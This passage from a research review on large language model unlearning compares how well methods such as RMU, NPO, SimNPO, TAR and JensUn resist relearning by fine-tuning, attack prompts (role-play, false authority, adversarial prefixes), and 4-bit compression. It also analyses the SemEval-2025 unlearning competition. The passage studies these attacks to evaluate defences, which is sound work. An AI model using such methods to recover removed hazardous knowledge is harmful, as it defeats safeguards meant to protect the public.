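An attacker can choose the learning rate, but Fan and colleagues used only one. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, tried five. They trained unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on hazardous biology until accuracy on WMDP passed 60%, or for about 510 steps. The results are averages over three seeds:

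| Model | Accuracy at start | Final accuracy at a rate of 10⁻⁶ | Steps to 60% at 10⁻⁵ | Steps to 60% at 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 48% | 61% | 20 | 10 |
| ELM | 20% | 61% | 23 | 20 |
| RMU | 26% | 56% | 30 | 23 |
| SimNPO | 34% | 50% | 40 | 30 |
| NPO | 28% | 51% | 40 | 46 |
| NPO+SAM | 28% | 46% | 43 | 63 |
| GradDiff | 23% | 44% | 70 | 50 |
| TAR | 29% | 31% | 66 | 66 |
| Hazardous texts filtered out of pretraining | 41% | – | Not reached (48%) | 126 |

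TAR looks almost immune at the lowest rate, but takes only 66 steps to undo at the two higher rates. Every earlier method that Rosati and colleagues tested reached 60% at one or more of the rates, including RR and RepNoise, which are not in the table. Ataee and Triantafillou cite other work in which a single fine-tuning step recovered forgotten knowledge.

The order of the methods mostly agrees with Fan and colleagues' relearning results. GradDiff, NPO and SimNPO take longer to undo than RMU and ELM, but the differences are a few dozen training steps, which would hardly slow an attacker who already has the weights and the data. The test measures how long each method delays relearning, and none delays it for long at a well-chosen learning rate.

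The first and last rows of the table are useful controls. The model without unlearning also gained more than 12 points, so this training does more than recover what unlearning hid. It may teach new facts or simply the format of the test. (Ataee and Triantafillou measured about 70% for Llama-3.1-8B before unlearning, so the two studies probably scored the questions differently.)

The filtered model comes from a different base, but it is the closest we have here to a retrained reference model. Even that model reached 60% after 126 steps at the highest rate, so no unlearning method can be expected to resist relearning forever. A fair target might be to relearn the material as slowly as a model that never saw it would learn it. At the same rate, TAR took about half as many steps as the filtered model, and RMU took less than a fifth.

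Rosati and colleagues explain the quick recovery with a standard result from optimization. For a smooth, convex loss and the best possible method that uses only gradients, the number of steps needed to get within $\epsilon$ of the lowest loss is

$$k \ge \sqrt{\frac{2L\,\|\theta_0-\theta_*\|^2}{\epsilon}} - 1$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the weights at the start of the attack, $\theta_*$ is the weights the attacker is looking for, and $L$ measures how sharply the loss curves. The formula assumes a convex loss, which real models don't have, so it is only a guide. According to the formula, a defender can slow an attacker by moving $\theta_0$ further from $\theta_*$ or by making the loss more sharply curved. The first option is limited because a pretrained model usually starts close to weights that suit a new task.

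Their own method, SpecDef, therefore increases the curvature. It greatly enlarges parts of a few weight matrices and adds layers that cancel the effect, so the model's outputs stay the same. When they applied it strongly enough to the ELM model, training broke the model within about ten steps at every learning rate they tried. They count that as a successful defence because a broken model is useless to an attacker.

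But an attacker who understands SpecDef can provably undo it by making the model larger, and the resources needed grow in proportion to the added size. The same limit applies to a broad class of methods that work by slowing training. SpecDef could stop people from removing safeguards by accident, but it can't be relied on against a skilled attacker.

### JensUn's resistance to retraining

JensUn, Singh and colleagues' method, was not part of this sweep. Its inventors call the forgetting "almost irreversible". To test that, Singh and colleagues retrained unlearned Llama-3.2-3B models for 600 steps. They used either 200 general-knowledge questions or the 400 retain questions, which cover topics close to the forgotten ones. The table shows the share of the 100 forgotten facts that each model could still give in answer to at least one version of the question:

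| Method | Before retraining | After general-knowledge questions | After retain questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 2% | 51% | 53% |
| KL-Div | 1% | 40% | 51% |
| RMU | 12% | 14% | 24% |
| JensUn, 200 unlearning steps | 0% | 3% | 23% |
| JensUn, 400 unlearning steps | 1% | 3% | 3% |

KL-Div, which uses a KL loss in place of JensUn's bounded one, forgot nearly as much as JensUn at first but then regained most of what it had forgotten. Doubling the number of unlearning steps made JensUn much more resistant without lowering its win rate on everyday instructions, but it helped GradDiff almost not at all. RMU again barely changed after unrelated training, which matches Fan and colleagues' finding.

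None of this retraining included the forgotten facts. In a harder test, the researchers trained the JensUn model on the forget questions for two of the five historical topics, then tested it on the 60 questions about the other three. It answered 3 correctly after 200 steps and 9 after 1,000. In another test, they retrained the model on up to half of the 20 questions about the Salem witch trials, and it never answered more than one of the remaining questions correctly.

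Testing on held-out facts is a good design because the answers are mostly names, dates and places that the model can't work out from the training questions. If the model answers correctly, it probably remembered the fact. It is harder to tell memory from new learning in the WMDP sweep.

The results are promising, but they don't contradict the sweep. Singh and colleagues attacked at only one learning rate, $10^{-5}$, and an isolated date may be easier to keep hidden than a whole field of biology. They also could not test models larger than 8B parameters. JensUn's low win rate in Yüce and colleagues' 8B experiment is another reason to check that a version that resists attack still works. A much stronger test would sweep learning rates on held-out facts and report the win rate as well.

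### Why two studies disagree about prompts

Fan and colleagues found that RMU and related methods were generally more vulnerable to attack prompts than GradDiff, NPO and SimNPO. Diamant and colleagues found almost the opposite in WMDP++. They tried three attacks on each model and reported the one that produced the highest accuracy. For biology, the results were:

| Method | Llama-3-8B: plain question | Llama-3-8B: best attack | Zephyr-7B: plain question | Zephyr-7B: best attack |
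|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 25% | 28% | 32% | 36% |
| ELM | 33% | 49% | 27% | 54% |
| NPO | 29% | 54% | 25% | 52% |
| SimNPO | 26% | 60% | 46% | 41% |
| OrthoGrad | 27% | 62% | 31% | 47% |

(SimNPO's score on Zephyr goes down because the "best attack" column leaves out the plain question. Its true worst case is 46%.)

On plain questions, RMU and SimNPO look equally good on Llama. Under attack, SimNPO's accuracy rises most of the way back to the original model's 69%, while RMU's barely changes.

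Both studies used an improved version of the same automatic prompt search, so the type of attack doesn't explain the disagreement. Damage to the models may explain part of it. In Fan and colleagues' study, NPO damaged the model more than RMU did, leaving it with 46% on MMLU compared with 60%, and they suggest that the NPO model's poor writing makes it hard to attack. In Diamant and colleagues' Llama runs, RMU did more damage, with 40% compared with 49% for NPO. In both cases, the model with the lower MMLU score resisted the attack better.

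That can't be the whole explanation, because SimNPO scored 37% on MMLU with Llama, even lower than RMU, and the search still recovered most of its biology knowledge. On Zephyr, the released RMU model kept 58% on MMLU and was still the hardest to attack. Prompt resistance seems to depend on the particular model and its tuning at least as much as on the family of methods.

The prompt search is also a better test of what remains in the weights than of what ordinary users could extract. It looks for a prefix that makes the unlearned model's activations resemble the original model's, and someone who has the original model has no need to attack the unlearned one. The search also used questions from WMDP itself, so Feng and colleagues' objection that a long enough prefix can supply some of the answers applies here too.

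Diamant and colleagues had a more obvious form of this problem with a fourth attack, in which a language model writes and refines the prompts. The prompts sometimes included the answer. The researchers fixed that, but the prompts still contained hints, so they left the attack out of their results.

The other two attacks use misleading conversations and need no access to the weights. They usually recovered little of the forgotten knowledge, and Diamant and colleagues conclude that the models are relatively safe when attackers lack full access. But one of these conversations raised the accuracy of ELM on Zephyr from 27% to 54%.

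On Llama, though, all five models scored close to 25% in biology after these conversations, and ELM scored lower than it had on plain questions. The long prompts may have stopped the models from answering sensibly, as happened when harmless examples were put before each question. If so, a conversation that didn't disrupt the model's answers might reveal more remaining knowledge.

### Attack prompts on TOFU

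Prompts can also bring back facts about TOFU's invented authors. Gupta and colleagues tested models unlearned with the four fine-tuning methods from their clean comparison. They asked each model about two forgotten authors using eight kinds of prompt, including role-play, false claims of authority and sentence completion. A second language model rewrote the prompts that failed. It had not been trained on TOFU, so it could not add the answers to the prompts.

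| | NPO | SimNPO | AltPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget quality on plain questions | 0.919 | 0.999 | 0.919 | 0.765 |
| Attacks that succeeded, average | 73% | 75% | 75% | 84% |
| Multiple-choice prompts | 48% | 50% | 45% | 70% |
| Completion prompts | 73% | 78% | 75% | 95% |

The same attacks succeeded 87.5% of the time on the model before unlearning. Judging by these figures, unlearning achieved very little, even with SimNPO, which had near-perfect forget quality.

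However, these figures almost certainly overstate the leak. A trained judge model scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how much of the answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a leak. When a person checked ten replies without seeing the scores, the judge turned out to be wrong on three. Two of the seven replies it had counted as leaks were not leaks, and it had missed one real leak. In one of the two false leaks, which the judge scored 0.74, the SimNPO model described an author's parents as an architect and a journalist, when the correct answer was a florist and a game developer.

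Gupta and colleagues also cite the strong correlation between the judge's scores and ROUGE (r = 0.92) as support. But a wrong answer can score high on ROUGE if the rest of the sentence matches the reference, so this agreement could partly reflect both measures overrating the same wrong answers.

The study also gives no results for a retrained model under the same attacks. Its main example is a prompt that gets SimNPO to say that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City. A model that had never been trained on information about him might well produce the same answer from his name. Repeated attempts also make a correct answer by chance more likely, as they did in the tests of repeated sampling.

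Some of the knowledge did survive. A model unlearned with NPO reproduced, word for word, a long sentence about how Nikolai Abilov's parents had influenced his writing, which no model would produce by guessing. The experiment can't show whether such cases make up most of the 73% or only a small part.

The differences between NPO, SimNPO and AltPO are too small to rank them, since each average comes from only 40 questions asked in eight ways. RMU's higher leak rate is more convincing because RMU was also the weakest of the four on plain questions, and the result agrees with Fan and colleagues' finding about prompts.

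### Compressing the model

Quantization is different from the other tests because developers often do it themselves, with no wish to recover anything. Fan and colleagues stored their NPO and RMU models in 8 and 4 bits per weight:

| Score | NPO: full precision | NPO: 8 bits | NPO: 4 bits | RMU: full precision | RMU: 8 bits | RMU: 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about the Harry Potter novels | 2.1 | 2.1 | 30.3 | 24.4 | 24.1 | 8.2 |
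| Questions on the Books retain set | 55.3 | 52.9 | 48.8 | 59.6 | 55.8 | 25.8 |
| WMDP biology | 28% | 28% | 28% | 27% | 27% | 26% |
| MMLU | 46% | 46% | 46% | 60% | 59% | 56% |

When compressed to 4 bits, the NPO model recovers about half of the original model's score on the novels, which was 59.4 in Lee and colleagues' tests. The RMU model appears to forget more, but its retain score also falls by more than half, so much of the loss is general damage. Someone who chose between the two methods based on full-precision results would get a quite different model after compression.

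Rounding could explain NPO's result. A 4-bit weight can take only 16 values and an 8-bit weight 256, so over the same range the gaps between 4-bit values are 17 times as wide. If unlearning moves a weight by much less than one gap, the old and new weights usually round to the same value, and compression undoes the change. The narrower gaps at 8 bits would also explain why 8-bit compression made almost no difference.

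It is less clear why the hazardous biology knowledge that NPO targeted didn't return as well. The WMDP runs may have moved the weights further. Multiple-choice accuracy may also have missed a change that written answers would reveal. JensUn passed a stricter version of this test. Singh and colleagues stored the 400-step model in 8 and 4 bits, and it answered none of the forgotten questions under any wording.

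The 4-bit score of 30.3 is close to the retrained model's 28.9, so it isn't a failure in itself. But compression changed the score by 28 points, so a developer who claims deletion has to test the version that users will run.

### When a broken model looks robust

An attack can't recover much from a model that can no longer answer questions. The clearest example is RMU on Llama in Diamant and colleagues' cybersecurity tests. The model's MMLU score had fallen to 23%, so although it scored 26.57% both on plain questions and under the best attack, this doesn't show that it resisted the attack. SimNPO also scored exactly 26.57% under both conversation attacks, so each model was probably answering every question with the same letter.

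Rankings based on how much accuracy rises after an attack are especially prone to this error. Fan and colleagues rank robustness this way, and their ranking puts IDK+AP above DPO even though IDK+AP finished last of the twelve methods on forgetting and utility combined. GradDiff's slow relearning in the sweep may have a similar cause. In Ataee and Triantafillou's WMDP runs, GradDiff left Llama-3.1-8B with 24% on MMLU, and a model that damaged has to relearn how to answer questions before it can show any knowledge of biology.

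Testers could separate the two cases with a control that measures the same attack's effect on harmless questions from the same field. If the attack restores ordinary virology but not the hazardous knowledge, the model's resistance is selective, whereas if it restores neither, the test shows only that the model is broken. For relearning, testers could also train the unlearned model on a harmless new subject and check that it learns about as fast as the original. None of the attack comparisons above reports such a control, so their robustness scores can be interpreted only alongside each model's scores for general ability and fluency.

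## What the SemEval-2025 competition showed

In most of the comparisons so far, researchers chose their own test data and settings, and many were also testing a method of their own. SemEval-2025 Task 4 was a public competition in which the organizers ran every team's code on data that the teams had not seen. (SemEval is a yearly workshop where research groups compete on shared language-processing problems.)

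A team from Athens won with GradDiff, which does badly in many published comparisons. The team's final score was 0.706 out of 1, while the organizers' own GradDiff run scored 0.243, so the training procedure mattered at least as much as the choice of loss. But the team's lead over second place came entirely from a membership inference test, and its model often replied with endlessly repeated numbers.

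### The data and the rules

The competition used a dataset that Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues (2025) describe in *LUME*. It has three subtasks:

| Subtask | Content | Forget documents | Retain documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | Short stories written by the language model Mixtral 8x7B | 199 | 194 |
| Personal details | Biographies of invented people, with birthdays, phone numbers, email and home addresses, and Social Security numbers | 203 | 202 |
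| Real biographies | Wikipedia articles from the training data of the OLMo models | 295 | 294 |

The organizers fine-tuned two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, until the models had memorized all the documents. Two tests measure how much of the documents' content a model can still reproduce. In one, the model continues a document from its opening, and ROUGE is used to compare the continuation with the real text. In the other, the model must answer a question exactly. The forget and retain sets are about the same size, whereas TOFU's retain set is at least nine times as large as its forget set.

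Teams received both models and part of the data in September 2024. For the final evaluation they had to submit code, not a finished model, because a team with the hidden retain set could have trained OLMo on that set alone and skipped unlearning, as Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues (2025) explain in *SemEval-2025 Task 4*. Each team could submit up to five versions. The organizers ran them on the hidden data with eight A100 GPUs and a one-hour limit, and counted each team's best valid result.

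### How the score works

The final score is the average of three parts:

$$\text{final} = \frac{T + P + \text{MMLU}}{3}, \qquad P = 1 - 2\,|\mathrm{AUC} - 0.5|$$

The task score $T$ is the harmonic mean of twelve results, one for each combination of subtask, test and set. On the forget set, each result is 1 minus the model's recall, so higher is always better. The privacy score $P$ comes from an attack that compares the model's loss on forgotten Wikipedia biographies with its loss on similar unseen ones. An AUC near 1 means that the forgotten texts still look familiar, and an AUC near 0 means that the model has over-forgotten them. (MUSE's AUC runs the other way.)

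These are the results of the winning team, AILS-NTUA, on the 7B model:

| | Stories: completion | Stories: questions | Personal details: completion | Personal details: questions | Real biographies: completion | Real biographies: questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 0.963 | 0.966 | 0.986 | 0.998 | 0.979 | 0.951 |
| Retain set | 0.493 | 0.758 | 0.995 | 0.990 | 0.556 | 0.844 |

The reciprocals of the six forget results add up to 6.16 and those of the retain results to 8.35, so

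$$T = \frac{12}{6.16 + 8.35} = 0.827$$

With a privacy score of 0.847 and an MMLU score of 0.443, the final score is 0.706.

A 7B model that had unlearned nothing would get 0 for $T$ and $P$ and 0.494 on MMLU, for a final score of about 0.16. To stop teams from winning with a model that had lost its general ability, the organizers excluded 7B models that scored below 0.371 on MMLU, which is 75% of the original model's score. They set no minimum for the 1B model because its MMLU score was already close to chance.

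### The results

The organizers received more than 100 submissions from 24 teams. The table shows every team that made the top five at either model size, and one 7B entry that the organizers disqualified. A dash means the team was outside the top five at that size.

| Team | Approach | $T$, 7B | $P$, 7B | MMLU, 7B | Final, 7B | Final, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILS-NTUA | GradDiff on small chunks of data | 0.827 | 0.847 | 0.443 | 0.706 | 0.688 |
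| ZJUKLAB | Two NPO models merged | 0.944 | 0.048 | 0.471 | 0.487 | 0.483 |
| YNU | Random labels, then alternating gradient ascent and retain training | 0.834 | 0.139 | 0.436 | 0.470 | – |
| Mr. Snuffleupagus | Adaptive RMU | 0.387 | 0.256 | 0.485 | 0.376 | 0.485 |
| ishumei-Chinchunmei | Reciprocal of the usual loss | 0.496 | 0 | 0.481 | 0.326 | – |
| SHA256 | GradDiff on the first few layers | 0.964 | 0.894 | 0.275 | Disqualified (0.711) | 0.652 |
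| Atyaephyra | NPO with small adapters | – | – | – | – | 0.586 |

(In the organizers' breakdown by subtask, the rows for ZJUKLAB and YNU appear to be swapped. The harmonic mean of each team's row matches the other team's task score.)

Most teams scored low, and a few scored far higher. Only three 7B entries did well on privacy, and most of the others scored close to zero. Among the 1B entries, the team in 13th place scored 0.36, about half the winner's score.

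The privacy score had by far the most influence on the ranking. Privacy could add up to 0.33 to a valid 7B model's score, while MMLU could add only about 0.04 over a model at the minimum. AILS-NTUA scored lower than ZJUKLAB on both other parts. Without privacy, ZJUKLAB would have won with 0.71, and AILS-NTUA would have tied with YNU at 0.64. Dorna and colleagues' TOFU ranking depended similarly on its privacy score.

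### Training on small chunks

The winning method appears in Premptis, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2025), *AILS-NTUA at SemEval-2025 Task 4*. It uses the ordinary GradDiff loss with equal weights, but changes how the model sees the data:

1. Freeze the original weights and add low-rank adapters (LoRA), which are small trainable matrices.
2. Split the forget set into chunks of 32 examples.
3. Follow each forget example with seven retain examples, taken in order from the retain set and starting again from the top when they run out.
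4. Train on the first chunk for five passes, then restart the learning-rate schedule and move on to the next chunk.

Each of the eight GPUs processed one example at a time, so every update combined one forget example with seven retain examples. A run took about 18 minutes on the public training data, well within the time limit.

In the team's tests, chunks of 32 worked best, and training on the whole forget set at once did clearly worse. The number of passes per chunk mattered even more. These are averages over three random seeds on the public training data, with a slightly smaller adapter than in the best configuration:

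| Passes per chunk | $T$ | $P$ | MMLU | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.828 | 0.119 | 0.453 | 0.467 |
| 5 | 0.868 | 0.883 | 0.413 | 0.721 |
| 7 | 0.944 | 0.585 | 0.430 | 0.653 |

After four passes, the forgotten texts could still be identified as training data, with an AUC of 0.94. After seven, the AUC had fallen to 0.29. The fifth pass raised the final score by 0.25, more than the gap between first and second place. A team that used the same method but happened to choose slightly worse settings could easily have finished in the middle of the rankings.

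### Merging two flawed models

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, addressed the difficulty of finding one setting that forgets the right amount. They trained two adapters with different weights and batch sizes but the same loss, which combined NPO, ordinary retain training and a KL retain loss. One model forgot too much and the other too little.

They then combined the adapters with a technique called TIES-Merging. It sets the smallest changes in each adapter to zero, chooses a direction (up or down) for each weight based on the larger changes, and averages only the changes that agree with that direction. The results on the public data looked excellent:

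| Model | $T$ | AUC (ideal 0.5) | MMLU | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgets too much | 0.968 | 0.022 | 0.431 | 0.481 |
| Forgets too little | 0.659 | 0.818 | 0.491 | 0.504 |
| Merged | 0.939 | 0.501 | 0.480 | 0.806 |

On the hidden data, the merged model's privacy score fell from 0.997 to 0.048, and its final score fell from 0.806 to 0.487. Xu and colleagues suggest that differences between the datasets may explain the drop. The balance also depended on how the adapters were merged. On the public data, a simple weighted combination of the same two adapters scored only 0.244.

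The organizers interpret the low privacy score as a sign that the model had kept some of the information. But $P$ penalizes both forgetting too little and forgetting too much, so the low score could also mean that the model forgot too much. This seems likelier, because the merged model's other scores were close to those of the over-forgetting adapter, whose privacy score was 0.045.

### Collapse and failure to forget

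The organizers also ran four standard methods, all with the same learning rate and ten passes through the data. Premptis and colleagues list the scores on the hidden data for the 7B model:

| Method | $T$ | $P$ | MMLU | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0.912 | 0.269 | 0.394 |
| Gradient ascent + KL | 0 | 0.916 | 0.269 | 0.395 |
| GradDiff | 0 | 0.382 | 0.348 | 0.243 |
| NPO, no retain loss | 0.021 | 0.080 | 0.463 | 0.188 |

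Gradient ascent destroyed the model and still got a higher final score than the fourth-place team. Only the minimum MMLU score requirement kept such a model off the leaderboard. NPO scored barely higher than a model with no unlearning at all. These runs used untuned settings, so they don't show how well the methods can perform. With the same settings, the 7B model generally forgot too much and the 1B model too little.

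Agrawal and Huang (2025), in *SHA256 at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, applied GradDiff only to the first few layers, where their tests suggested the model stores facts about people, and raised the retain weight whenever the retain loss grew. Their entry had the highest 7B score of any team in the organizers' report, but its MMLU score fell to 0.275, below the required minimum. Two other teams probably fell below the minimum too. *NeuroReset*, by Bhavankar, Sevalia and colleagues, reports a 7B score of 0.420, and P and Garlapati (2025) report 0.409. Either score would have earned fourth place, but neither team is in the official top five.

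Other entries produced almost no forgetting. Kudelya and Shirnin (2025), in *Lacuna Inc. at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, tried to change mainly the weights that matter least to the retain set. All three of their settings scored zero on privacy, and the most aggressive one got a final score of 0.157, slightly worse than no unlearning.

Sun and Li (2025), in *iShumei-Chinchunmei at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, replaced gradient ascent with a loss that has a floor:

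$$\ell_f = \frac{1}{\ell(y|x)}$$

Its gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by $1/\ell^2$, so the updates shrink as the answer becomes less likely. The submitted entry also trained the model on refusals, which weakened the forgetting. The team later found a better combination but didn't have enough computing power to finish it before the deadline.

Dosajh and Sanghi's *Mr. Snuffleupagus at SemEval-2025 Task 4* applied adaptive RMU to three layers. The resulting 7B model showed both kinds of error: it kept more than half of its answers to questions about the stories it was meant to forget, and its score for completing real biographies in the retain set fell to 0.145. It still had the best MMLU score of the top five, so MMLU was again a poor guide to how much related knowledge the model had lost.

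### What the blind test adds

The competition shows that results on the data used for tuning can be misleading. ZJUKLAB used the public data to choose its merging technique and settings, then scored 0.32 points lower on the hidden data. SHA256's runs on public data kept MMLU at 0.39 or higher, but its submission's MMLU fell well below the minimum. AILS-NTUA's score dropped only from 0.751 to 0.706, which is good evidence that its settings carried over to new documents from the same source.

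The size of the hidden dataset may have affected these changes, because more examples mean more updates. Agrawal and Huang blame their loss on hidden data about twice the size of the public data. Premptis and colleagues describe the hidden set as about as large as the public training portion. LUME has 4,394 examples, of which 2,780 are public. That leaves about 1,600, so the larger estimate is probably wrong.

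Each team also had a strong reason to tune its own method well, so the competition is a useful test of whether GradDiff deserves to be dismissed. The organizers list eleven systems in order of their 7B results, and versions of GradDiff are first and last.

The one-hour limit made the final runs comparable, but teams developed their methods under different conditions. AILS-NTUA used the same kind of eight-GPU machine as the organizers, while Sun and Li had a single GPU. Several teams had never tested their code on more than one GPU, and the organizers had to modify almost every submission by hand. A bug ended Atyaephyra's 7B run early. After fixing it, the team came third at 1B with the same basic approach, NPO with adapters (Bronec and Helcl, 2025). Teams could also benefit from luck on the hidden data because only the best of up to five entries counted.

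### Problems with the target

Premptis and colleagues built an approximate retrained reference model by fine-tuning the original OLMo on the public retain data alone. This model scored 0.844 on task performance and 0.898 on privacy. If its MMLU score was about 0.49, its final score would be roughly 0.74, below the 0.751 their unlearned model got on the same data.

The invented biographies follow a common template, and every email address has the form firstname_lastname@me.com, so the retrained model could answer about one in five questions about personal details it had never seen. These correct guesses lower its forget score, and a model that replies "10 10 10" scores better than it does.

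AILS-NTUA's model did produce such replies, even to some retain prompts and general questions. Updating the model on one example at a time fixed most of them and raised MMLU to 0.519, but the method was too slow for the team to submit. That more fluent model would score only 0.69 under the competition's formula. Sun and Li saw a similar problem with the 1B model. Training without any retain data scored 0.547, but they rejected that version because its general ability was damaged, and preferred a more balanced one that scored 0.421.

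Xu and colleagues make the same criticism of the membership inference score. Their merged model had an AUC of 0.501 on the public data, very close to the ideal 0.5, yet it answered "6 6 6" when asked which city the Eiffel Tower is in. Its accuracy on 50 common-knowledge questions fell from 88% to 35%, while its MMLU score hardly changed.

An AUC of 0.5 may also not be the right target. The original OLMo model had an AUC of 0.46 before the organizers fine-tuned it, and AILS-NTUA's retrained model had 0.45. The forgotten and unseen biographies probably differ in ways unrelated to training. A model that matched the retrained one would lose about 0.1 on the privacy score.

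The competition used only OLMo models, which the organizers had fine-tuned on all the target documents. The ranking is therefore better evidence about removing recently memorized documents than about removing hazardous knowledge learned in pretraining. The organizers also didn't test whether the forgotten text returned after further training or compression.

The organizers considered it infeasible to compare against a retrained model because that would require repeating the pretraining. AILS-NTUA approximated such a model with only a short round of fine-tuning. The resulting model answered 3% of the questions about the forgotten real biographies, even though those texts were in OLMo's pretraining data. A future competition could use a model like this as the target and add a fluency test to stop rewarding teams for garbled replies.

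## Checking published leads on shared code and against tuned baselines

Researchers who introduce an unlearning method also run the older methods they compare it with, and they usually rank their own first. Some of these leads hold up when another team repeats the comparison. SimNPO usually still beats NPO, and RMU is still hard to beat at removing hazardous knowledge. Other leads disappear or are largely due to weak settings for the older methods. For example, GradDiff with a well-chosen retain weight sometimes matches or beats methods published years later.

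### What OpenUnlearning standardizes

Each benchmark originally came with its own code, so moving a method from one to another meant rewriting the method. Dorna and colleagues found that NPO's formula differed between TOFU's code and MUSE's, that RMU was implemented only for WMDP, and that none of the three benchmarks included UNDIAL.

Their library, OpenUnlearning, puts the methods, benchmarks and metrics in one place. A researcher writes a method as a Python class that changes the loss, the optimizer or the training loop, then lists its settings in a configuration file. One command trains and tests the method on any of the three benchmarks. Researchers can also use one benchmark's metrics on another. For example, MUSE's privacy test now works on TOFU, because Dorna and colleagues generated extra invented authors that no model had trained on. They also replaced TOFU's original starting models,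 which had tokenization problems, with Llama 3 models of three sizes.

The library came out in March 2025 with only the TOFU and MUSE benchmarks. By the time of the paper, it had nine methods, some from outside contributors, and people had downloaded its models more than 20,000 times. The TOFU and MUSE repositories now direct users to it. In November 2026, *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* used the library to run eleven methods.

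Dorna and colleagues also released more than 450 trained models, about 400 of which had undergone unlearning, so others can test a new metric or attack without training anything. *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* (2026), for instance, took its models from the library.

Other shared code covers parts of the same work. The LM Evaluation Harness runs general tests such as MMLU, and OpenUnlearning uses it for WMDP. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* comes with an open benchmark, GEMMU, for models that process images.

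Shared code fixes the formulas but not the settings. Gupta and colleagues and Tang and Khanna both used Dorna and colleagues' library to run SimNPO on Llama 3.2 3B with TOFU's 20-author set:

| SimNPO | Gupta and colleagues | Tang and Khanna |
|---|---|---|
| Forget quality | 0.984 | 7 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Gap from the retrained model ($D$) | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| PrivLeak | −1% | −62% |

The second model clearly forgot too little, and one likely reason is the large batch size. Tang and Khanna used 128 examples per update, so ten passes through 400 questions gave only 30 to 40 updates, compared with about 125 at Dorna and colleagues' batch size of 32.

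The starting model can differ too. MUSE's released models were trained on raw text, so *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* first fine-tuned them on question-answer pairs. Its MUSE scores are therefore not directly comparable with those in the original MUSE paper.

### NPO on Zephyr-7B

NPO's published results on Zephyr-7B look contradictory. MMLU is 53% in Tang and Khanna's paper and 42% in Diamant and colleagues' WMDP++ tests. *CALIBURN* (2026) and *RA$^2$* (2026), which each introduce a new method, report higher figures still:

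| Source | Hazardous biology | Hazardous cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 66% | 42% | 59% |
| Diamant and colleagues | 25% | 33% | 42% |
| Tang and Khanna | – | 33% | 53% |
| *CALIBURN*, three epochs | – | 37% | 55% |
| *CALIBURN*, one epoch | – | 40% | 57% |
| *RA$^2$*, with a KL retain loss | 53% (average of both) | 53% (average of both) | 58.5% |

Differences in how much each run forgot explain most of the contradiction. The three runs that targeted only cybersecurity fit a single trade-off, in which MMLU falls steadily as the model forgets more. The *RA$^2$* run kept nearly all of its MMLU score because the model forgot almost nothing.

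Diamant and colleagues' model scores as well on cybersecurity as Tang and Khanna's, but it has also dropped to chance on biology. That additional forgetting probably explains why it lost 11 more points on MMLU. Diamant and colleagues downloaded the model rather than training it, and tested it in both fields, so its cybersecurity row shows the full MMLU loss but only part of the forgetting.

The amount of training may also matter. *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets* (2025) ran NPO for 2,000 steps on Zephyr's biology task and RMU for 200 (800 texts in batches of four). Any damage that builds up over a long run would therefore mostly affect NPO.

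### How much effort the older methods get

Many papers give the older methods little tuning. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) ran GradDiff, DPO, NPO and RMU at OpenUnlearning's default settings. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025) used one learning rate for all five of its fine-tuned baselines on MUSE. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) searched four learning rates. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* tried seven retain weights for GradDiff and 21 combinations for RMU, but lists no learning rate search, although the learning rate is often the most important setting.

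Tang and Khanna's results show how much extra tuning can inflate a lead. They tuned five existing methods, added their own loss, CLReg, to each, and then searched 20 more settings for the combined version. CLReg improved the overall score in all 25 pairs of method and test.

On Llama 3.2 3B, CLReg raised SimNPO's average score from 0.69 to 0.79. The gain hardly varied across three seeds, so it isn't due to chance. But training plain SimNPO for 15 epochs instead of 10 raised its score from 0.688 to 0.734, nearly half of that gain. Tang and Khanna say that CLReg helps most where the original method was badly calibrated.

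Their paper also gives three scores for plain SimNPO on this model: 0.713, 0.688 and 0.724. The second comes from a different copy of the starting model. The drop of 0.025 from the first score to the second is larger than SimNPO's lead of 0.017 over RMU (0.696) in the main results.

### Tuned GradDiff

Tang and Khanna invented none of the older methods, so their table is still useful for comparing them. The score is the harmonic mean of forgetting and retained ability. PDU is a 2025 method that treats unlearning as a constrained optimization problem.

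| Method | TOFU, 3B | TOFU, 8B | MUSE Books | MUSE News | WMDP cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| NPO | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| SimNPO | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| UNDIAL | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| PDU | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| RMU | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.68 (published figures) |

GradDiff nearly ties with NPO on the smaller TOFU model and beats NPO, SimNPO and PDU on cybersecurity, but it comes last on the larger TOFU model and does badly on Books. The chosen weight on the forget loss was 1 for News, 0.4 for TOFU and only 0.01 for Books. At that weight on Books, the model still predicted 94% of the tokens in the novels correctly.

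On News, GradDiff and SimNPO score almost the same on every measure because of how SimNPO was tuned. Tang and Khanna chose $\beta=0.05$ for SimNPO. *TULIP* (2026) notes that SimNPO turns into gradient ascent, scaled by answer length, as $\beta$ approaches zero, so at this setting it is in effect the older GradDiff method.

GradDiff did even better on image models. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* compared nine methods after a separate search for each one. The benchmark ranks them by the average score on retain questions minus the average on forget questions, using examples that the models hadn't trained on:

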